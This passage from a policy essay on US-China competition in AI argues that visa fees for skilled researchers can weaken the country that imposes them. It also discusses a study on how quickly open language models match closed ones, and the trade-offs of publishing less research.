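Restrictions on movement can easily hurt the country that imposes them. The United States now charges $100,000 for some visas for skilled foreign workers. Suppose 100 leading researchers would work in the United States and 50 in China, but ten of the first 100 stay in China because of the fee. The United States would then have 90 and China 60, reducing the American advantage from 2:1 to 1.5:1. Screening people with access to secret methods might slow some leaks with less harm, but a general fee mostly turns away people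 who would have strengthened the leader.

Publishing research mainly helps followers catch up. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Three eras are very few for a trend, and the series starts with Llama 2, an American model. Their measure also tracks how quickly followers match the first model of an era, and by then the leader may already have a better one.

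If American companies publish less, Chinese developers will have to rediscover more methods, which should slow them somewhat, but American companies would also learn less from one another. Chinese developers currently publish more about their best models than the leading American companies do. If they responded by becoming secretive too, American companies would lose a source of ideas for using chips more efficiently.
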